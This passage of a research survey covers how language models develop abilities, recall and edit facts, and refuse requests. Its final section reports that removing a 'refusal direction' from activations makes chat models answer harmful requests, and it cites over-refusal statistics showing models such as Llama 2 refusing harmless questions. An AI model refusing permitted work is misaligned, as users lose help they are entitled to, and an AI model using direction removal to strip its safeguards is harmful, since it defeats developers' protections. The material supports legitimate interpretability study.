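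| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps, then left alone | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

When Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention throughout training, the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy never came. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for the model to develop grammatical abilities. This is a little too strong, since the penalised model still scored 67% on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%, and they acknowledge that it eventually learned other ways to handle some of the grammar. The penalty may also have hurt performance simply because it made the model attend less, for any purpose, to a word's grammatical partners, which are often the most informative words in the sentence.

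Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar and made it worse at almost everything else. A researcher who knew only that syntactic attention heads appear just before grammatical ability might have expected the reward to help.

The short penalty gave the lowest loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that crowds out another useful one if the model learns it too early. With the penalty on, the loss showed a separate sudden drop at around 6,000 steps, which they interpret as the model learning this other strategy. Syntactic attention developed strongly if they lifted the penalty well before the drop, but the usual spike never appeared if they lifted it long afterwards. Lifting the penalty during the drop was worst, and damaged the model on every measure.

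These experiments illustrate the developmental approach to interpretability, in which researchers study how a mechanism forms as well as what it does in the finished model. Earlier researchers had found that removing syntactic heads from trained models hurt performance more than removing other heads. But the rest of a trained network has adapted to having those heads, so removing them may cause damage even if the skill could have developed without them. Chen and colleagues compare this possibility to the human tailbone, a leftover that is hard to remove cleanly. Changing the training process directly tests whether the model needs the structure to learn, and Şahin and colleagues later used this approach to study copying.

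### Whether the jumps come from the measurements

Researchers have reported many abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger, and often call them emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps.

Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who marks only whole answers will see poor performance followed by a jump, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily.

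Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on multiplication and addition with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the apparent jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of them relied on two all-or-nothing metrics. Finally, they created apparent jumps in image networks that improved smoothly with size by counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a cutoff.

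The objection is convincing for many of the cases it addresses, but those cases compare models of different sizes, while grokking and BERT's learning of grammar occur within a single model during training. In grokking, the test loss, a continuous measure, also drops suddenly. Chen and colleagues also checked their transitions with continuous measures and still found the jumps.

There are also counterexamples among larger models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice questions, began to improve only once a model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. This held whether the researchers counted correct answers or measured the probability the model gave to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves allowed that some emergent abilities might be real.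 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. For example, models trained from different random starting points sometimes split into strong and weak performers on a task instead of spreading evenly between the two.

Even a real jump in performance may not come from a sudden change in any one part. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect changed the whole model abruptly. In grokking, too, a gradual internal change comes before the sudden change in test loss. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves by scoring the same answers differently, but Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network to find theirs.

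John Krakauer, who led the 2017 argument for putting behaviour first, has since co-written a paper on this question. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a language model's behaviour alone cannot establish that the network has entered a new phase. Researchers also need to show that the network has reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description of how it works. The paper gives Chen and colleagues' study as a candidate for this kind of evidence. This is compatible with John Krakauer's earlier view, because a jump in behaviour still shows researchers what the internal evidence has to explain.

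### Finding transitions without knowing the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network's five frequencies to calculate restricted and excluded loss, so nobody could have used these measures to watch an unfamiliar network learn. The local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, can be calculated without knowing the frequencies.

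The coefficient measures how much freedom there is to change a network's weights without making its predictions worse. Imagine a network with only two weights, *x* and *y*, whose best setting is zero for both. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², any change to either weight makes it worse. The settings with a loss below some small limit form a disc, and making the limit 100 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100. If the loss is just *x*², then *y* has no effect. The acceptable settings form a strip, and the stricter limit shrinks its area by a factor of only 10. In general,

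area of acceptable settings ∝ (limit)^λ,

where λ is the coefficient in simple cases like these. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights make no difference, so one can also read it as a sign of a simpler model. Real networks have far too many weights for this calculation, so researchers estimate the coefficient by trying many small changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rises.

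Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, and then looked for changes in the model that matched:

| Training steps | What the model learned or formed |
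|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, along with better use of context |

The researchers found no clear change in the fifth and final stage. During the second stage, the heads that would later copy text were starting to work together before there was any measurable effect on the model's attention patterns or output.

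The coefficient can show when something has changed but not what changed. Hoogland and colleagues still had to test the model's behaviour and individual attention heads to interpret each stage, and they chose those tests knowing what earlier researchers had found in similar models. They also did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. The coefficient fell in some stages, and existing theories of how networks develop do not fully explain why.

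In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to grokking. They derived formulas for it in small networks that use squared terms, and described grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a general one with a lower coefficient. In their account, the coefficient indicates which solution is statistically preferable, but the details of training determine when the network moves to it. This limits the coefficient's use for forecasting. Researchers also disagree about what kind of change grokking is. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that some treat it as a phase transition in the physicist's sense, while others compare it to the slow relaxation of glass.

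### How far forecasts reach

Most of the detailed evidence comes from very small models. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from the training of large language models in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes over the same text. Large models sometimes behave in a broadly similar way, but nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to them.

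Large models also learn so many things at once that individual jumps disappear in the average loss. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a 2026 method for detecting these jumps by grouping training examples whose losses fall in similar ways. Some groups share a concept that the model learned abruptly, with no visible sign in the overall loss curve. The method helps researchers find transitions they had not thought to test for, but only after the transitions have happened.

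Nearly all the evidence that internal changes could give early warning of new abilities is also retrospective. Researchers have usually studied a finished mechanism and then searched for its beginnings in saved copies of the model. Barez and colleagues found no case of anyone using the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. A real forecast would also have to avoid false alarms, which are easy to overlook when researchers start from a jump they know occurred.

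One of the more promising forecasting methods uses no internal measurements. In 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used that relationship to predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

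## Factual recall, from quiz questions to internal locations

Language models learn many facts from predicting text, and researchers first studied this through behavioural tests. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They called their collection of these sentences LAMA. Its largest part covers about 34,000 facts and 41 relations, such as a person's profession or a country's official language. Each relation has one hand-written sentence pattern.

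BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, ranked the correct word first for 32.3% of these facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT-large did best, at 74.5%, on one-to-one relations such as countries and their capitals. On a smaller set of facts about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, it scored 10.5%. The marking was strict enough that the model's first choice for "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", "dogs", counted as wrong because the expected answer was "dog".

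Petroni and colleagues knew that a different sentence might get a better answer, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the wording matters. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 patterns for 38 relations, so a model has to complete both "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". They made the task easier than LAMA by letting the model choose only among plausible answers, such as a list of television networks. BERT-large's results were:

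| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct with LAMA's original wording | 48.1% |
| Same answer, right or wrong, to two wordings of a question | 61.1% |
| Correct with at least one wording | 65.7% |
| Correct with every wording | 29.5% |

BERT-large therefore knew about two-thirds of the facts if one correct answer counts as knowing a fact, and less than a third if it doesn't. Consistency alone doesn't show knowledge, since a rule that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

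### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

These tests could not show how a model finds an answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to study this. The paper also used ParaRel's paraphrases to build a new dataset, CounterFact, so the mechanistic work drew directly on the behavioural work.

In causal tracing, a researcher runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first run is a normal one, and the researcher saves the model's activations. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% in this run.

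In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle". The sentence still needs a city to complete it, but the noise obscures which landmark it is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.

In the third run, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces the activation at one position and layer with its saved value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carried information needed for the answer. The researcher repeats this for every position and layer to see which activations restore most of the lost probability.

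Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring last-layer activations near the end of the sentence recovered much of this loss, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name also had a large effect. For the Space Needle this token is "le", because the model splits "Needle" in two. Restoring the activation at this token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

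Most of this earlier effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring only their output at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues restored activations in the lowest layers but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that token in their noisy state, the benefit disappeared. They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers work like a memory that takes in a representation of the subject and returns facts about it.

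### Rewriting a fact

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A feed-forward part ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights, *W*. ROME treats the list *k* that the model computes for "Space Needle" as a key, and the product *Wk* as what the layer recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first search for an output *v* that would make the model answer "Paris". They then change the weights so that the key produces *v*. In the simplest case, the formula is

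new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Suppose *k* is (1, 0), the layer now returns (2, 0), and the researchers want it to return (0, 2). The formula adds the difference, (−2, 2), to the first column of *W* and leaves the second unchanged. A landmark whose key is (0, 1) uses only the second column, so the model's output for it stays the same. Real keys overlap, so ROME includes a correction to limit the damage to other facts.

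Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in almost every edited sentence and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, such as other landmarks in Seattle, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did worse, scoring 87.9% on paraphrases and 40.4% on similar subjects.

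One edit to the model changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The new fact affected more than one sentence of the model's later output, but that output also described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, a made-up detail that was not part of the edit.

### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing shows which activations matter but says little about how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the sentence. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model recalled correctly. In their account, the models would complete the Space Needle sentence as follows:

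1. The early feed-forward layers add many associations to the activation at "le", such as words about towers, tourism and Seattle.
2. The last position in the sentence takes in information from "is in the city of", which indicates what kind of answer to look for.
3. Attention heads in later layers use this information to pick out "Seattle" from the associations at "le" and copy it to the last position.

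For the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the activation at the last subject token into a ranking of words. By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", the related words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the output of the early feed-forward layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

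They established the order of the other steps by preventing the last position from attending to certain words. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, mostly in earlier layers, while blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers.

For the third step, they checked whether the word an attention layer promoted most strongly was the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads did more than copy the strongest association.

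The account therefore describes the typical case and leaves a sizeable minority of facts unexplained. It also gives attention a larger role than Meng and colleagues did. In about 30% of the cases where attention picked out the answer in GPT-2 XL, the weights of an attention head already linked the subject to the answer, so at least some factual knowledge seems to be in attention heads as well as feed-forward layers.

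*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important for factual recall in GPT-style models, but reports that models based on Qwen, a family from Alibaba, rely more on attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, some of which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The overall pattern held in all four, with facts depending on an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the answer, though recall was more spread out in the models that fill in hidden words.

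### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Meng and colleagues found support for this in averages over many facts, where edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last subject token. Hase and colleagues tested it fact by fact, tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and then using ROME to edit each one at several layers.

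The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts that the tracing located there. The tracing located many facts in layers well outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet editing within that range still worked.

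ROME may have left little variation to explain, since it achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer but the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less on average, and tracing still added at most about three percentage points.

Hase and colleagues still saw some value in causal tracing, which had correctly identified the last token of the subject as the place to edit. In their view, tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a large enough change in one layer may outweigh the contributions of several others. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

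Guo and colleagues gave a more optimistic reply in 2024. They located the components that look up facts about a subject, the first of Geva and colleagues' steps, and trained only those components. Their edits held up better when they changed the format of the question, and the facts they had removed were harder to restore by retraining. Locating a mechanism can therefore help with editing, at least when researchers know what the located part does and judge the edit by more than its immediate success.

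Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raised the opposite problem, that an edit may work in the wrong place. They studied truthfulness in general instead of single facts. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by steering those heads. With the same steering method, 16 random heads did much worse, which seemed to confirm the choice. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set, the random heads did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found that editing any one of five of them worked about as well as training the whole model.

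The traces also vary with wording, as BERT's answers did. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 for one sentence, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. Three sentences are only an illustration, but a method whose results depend this much on wording can't be used to pick a single layer to edit.

A trace shows that an activation carries enough information to restore the answer to a particular sentence, and a successful edit shows that changing certain weights can change the answer. Neither shows that the fact is absent elsewhere, so it is too strong to claim that a model "stores" the fact in the layer that was traced or edited. Barez and colleagues note that transformers often hold the same information in many components, and they recommend treating localisation as a first step towards an explanation.

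A model can be designed to store facts in definite locations. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a network with a separate memory divided into units called experts. Suppressing the expert identified for a fact lowered recall to 17% on average over five training runs, while suppressing other experts hardly affected it. Most claims about where ordinary language models store facts lack such a control.

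### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that the Space Needle is a famous landmark in Seattle can usually use the fact in either direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings that kept the same order. They then asked about the facts in both directions:

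| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

For facts with the name first, the researchers also checked the probabilities the model assigned to names when given the description. It assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so the failure was not just a weak memory that didn't show up in its answers. Using larger models, adding data, and including training examples that showed other facts in both orders did not help.

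Real facts showed a weaker version of the same effect. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave a correct name 79% of the time. When they asked for the famous children of the parents it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

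The three-step account helps explain the failure. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in Seattle" during training learns to predict "Seattle" from the preceding words, so it learns to add "Seattle" to the associations at "Needle". That sentence doesn't train it to add "Space Needle" to the associations at "Seattle". If the model stored the fact as a neutral link between the two names, it should be able to answer both questions.

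Mechanistic researchers had already noticed the asymmetry. Meng and colleagues mentioned among ROME's limitations that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Berglund and colleagues showed that the asymmetry also affects facts learned in ordinary training, and that it can be severe. They also found that a model can reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. The model can therefore make the inference but has difficulty retrieving what it learned in training.

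Later research traced much of the problem to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. On one of the reversed tasks, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A training method designed to address this raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. Transformers can therefore recall facts in reverse much better when trained differently.

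### Questions that need two facts

Another behavioural weakness is a clue to the order in which models retrieve facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. Models often know both facts but still get the combined question wrong when they have to answer immediately.

In 2024 Biran and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' layers and found that models usually identify the intermediate person (Lennon, in this example) in early layers and work out the final answer in later ones. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that could have supplied facts about him. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to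 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly.

This figure is generous, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a success if any one of them worked. It still shows that the model often had the facts it needed but too few suitable layers left to use them. The result also limits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers could store a fact. If a model could look up any fact at any layer, moving an activation to an earlier layer should not help.

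In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate fact, although the researchers also found a more direct connection between Dallas and Austin.

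A well-known fact may have such a shortcut because Dallas and Austin appear together in the training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled this out by fine-tuning models on pairs of invented facts. When the two facts appeared only in separate documents, models including GPT-4o could combine them by writing out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance without written reasoning. The failure proved less general in a 2025 version of the study, where models also succeeded without writing out the step if one of the two facts was a real one learned in the original training.

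*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* suggests that a different design could remove the bottleneck. Its network runs the same layers and uses the same memory several times, so it can look up a second fact after finding the first. Suppressing the expert for a fact only at the first lookup did much less damage than suppressing it at every lookup, which indicates that the network retrieves the same fact more than once. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and an activation passes through it once per token. Current models that reason in writing avoid this limit by writing out the intermediate answer and processing it from the first layer.

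### Why models invent answers

Models also sometimes give a confident answer when they have no fact to recall, which is called hallucination. Users and researchers knew about this behaviour long before anyone had a mechanistic explanation. One possible explanation was that the model has no internal sign of whether it knows the subject.

Ferrando and colleagues found such signs in 2024 in Google's Gemma 2 models. They began with a behavioural test much like LAMA, asking about sports players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search for features that separated the two groups, and found some that did so across all four kinds of entity.

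Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about known entities, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about unknown ones. The researchers had found these features in the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, so the later training probably reused an existing ability to recognise names. The "unknown" features also reduced later heads' attention to the entity. This would interfere with the last of the three steps described by Geva and colleagues, in which heads extract the answer.

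In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, to describe a larger circuit for the same behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model therefore answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

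They also examined a natural error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. They attribute this to the model recognising his name and therefore no longer declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall a suitable paper. This would explain why models often invent details about moderately famous people. But the explanation covers particular examples in one model and doesn't show how many invented answers arise this way.

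### Facts that models encode but do not state

The opposite failure is also common. In 2025 Gekhman and colleagues compared the knowledge three open models could express with the knowledge contained in their activations. For each question, they paired every correct answer they had collected with every incorrect one, and scored the model by the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. They ranked the answers once by the probabilities the model gave them and once by a probe trained on its activations.

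On average, the score from activations was 40% higher. For example, if a model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in 50% of pairs, the probe would do so in 70%. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so LAMA would have counted these facts as unknown.

The result depends on the probe, which was trained on correct and incorrect answers and may have learned general signs of a plausible answer. It also concerns recognising a supplied answer, which is easier than recalling one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses this gap between generating facts and verifying them.

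Calderon and colleagues returned to purely behavioural tests in 2026 and reached a similar conclusion about much stronger models. They estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts in a new test based on Wikipedia, and that many of the models' remaining errors came from failing to recall facts they had learned. The models had the most difficulty with obscure facts and reversed questions. When they could reason before answering, they recalled many of the facts they had otherwise missed.

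## Refusal and its direction in activations

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Models also decline questions that are too incomplete to answer, or that concern someone they have no facts about, like the invented Michael Batkin. Researchers have mostly studied refusals of harmful requests. Developers trained this behaviour in, so nobody had to discover it. An unintended side effect is that models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

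### Harmless questions about killing and coke

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this side effect with 250 harmless questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these, so they added 200 unsafe questions that differ from the harmless ones by only a few words. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) to "kill a person".

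They read all the answers themselves and counted mixtures of refusing and complying as partial refusals. When someone asked about killing time at an airport, for instance, Meta's Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. The results for the harmless questions were:

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
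| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned a safe context, including one about killing someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Mistral 7B rarely refused harmless questions, but it also complied with more unsafe ones than the other models did. GPT-4 did best overall, though it refused about half of the questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

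Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning that models had become too sensitive to particular words. This was a reasonable guess about the mechanism, based only on behaviour. The behavioural results were useful even without a known mechanism. Llama 2's developers removed the system prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism.

Current models have nearly solved this test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reports that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest's questions, though newer collections of harmless questions still reveal differences between them. Many of the refusals users now see come from separate classifiers that companies run alongside the model, so research on the model's own activations can't explain them.

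### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the mechanism of refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). They found a direction for each model by taking the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. They then tested the direction on instructions they had not used to find it.

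The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer when the researchers removed the direction from the activations. When the researchers added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This is causal evidence because the request stays the same and only the activations change. The two interventions together are stronger evidence than either alone. Removing a direction might stop refusals just by damaging something else the model needs, but this is less likely when adding the same direction causes refusals, as it does in 13 models.

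Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effects, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. They found it by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, this method couldn't separate harm from refusal. Separating them requires requests that are harmless but refused, like those in XSTest, or harmful but answered.

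### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both kinds of request. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmless requests that the model would refuse resembled other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it would answer resembled other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by what the model was about to do, so refused requests resembled each other whether or not they were harmful. Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first point and found that adding it also made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only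 about 0.1. (This measure is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.)

Both directions can cause refusals, so telling them apart required a test in which they should have different effects. A model was told that a user wanted to make a cake, and it had to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

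The result is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the user wanted to make a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably just favours negative words, since a literal reading of the "No" would mean that the model now considered bomb-making harmless. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary also objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way, and called it an interesting question whether models have any broader concept of declining.

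*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the separation with evidence from a multilingual model. The model's harm signal was strongest in its middle layers and was shared across English and several Indian languages, though stronger in English. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to this signal and grew much larger in later layers. A model could therefore detect harm in every language and still refuse less reliably in some.

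### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They used optimisation, rather than a comparison of averages, to search for directions with both of the effects Arditi and colleagues described, and found cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts. All the models they tested had cones with up to five basic directions, although the effects became less reliable as that number grew.

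The basic directions were at right angles to each other but not necessarily independent. Removing one in early layers could weaken another in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either of two directions had to leave the other's strength unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that passed this test and affected refusal. Removing several of these together had more effect than removing one, and they concluded that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms.

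Independent directions could also each control refusal when a single total determines whether the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activations add up to more than 4. A harmful request produces (3, 3), and a harmless one produces (0, 0). Setting either number to zero lowers the harmful request's total to 3, so the model no longer refuses it. Adding 5 to either number makes the model refuse the harmless request. The two numbers correspond to two independent directions, and any positive mixture of those directions would also work.

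Some evidence suggests that real models are partly like this. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed refusal directions for two models in three ways. The directions were not very similar (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but they affected the output through largely the same circuit.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of crime-related requests, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. For example, the direction for requests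 that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of features shared by all 11 kinds and many others specific to one or a few.

Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob. Their main comparison can't fully establish this, because they added the directions so strongly that the models usually refused nearly everything, which would hide many differences between the directions. Removing the safety direction revealed more, since the models then refused few harmful requests but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge share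 a main direction but also have separate components.

The experiments therefore conflict less than the papers' titles do. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing one direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests. They did not show that it was the only such direction, and later research found many others. Zhao and colleagues addressed a different question by separating refusal from an earlier assessment of harm.

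### Whether the direction explains refusal

Krakauer and colleagues' test for understanding was whether a finding would help someone program a robot to reproduce the behaviour being studied. The refusal direction alone would not help much, because a programmer who knew it would still not know how the model turns the words of a request into a strong signal along that direction, or which requests should produce one.

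Cheng and colleagues explain part of what happens after someone adds the refusal direction. In three models, about 10% of the connections after that point were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. The effect depended more on the information that attention heads copy than on which parts of the text they copy it from. Preventing changes in that information removed 64% of the effect, while keeping every head's attention weights at their normal values removed only about 9%. Some heads turned the direction into output that favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". These experiments help explain how the direction works, but they don't show how an ordinary request leads to a refusal, because the researchers added the direction themselves.

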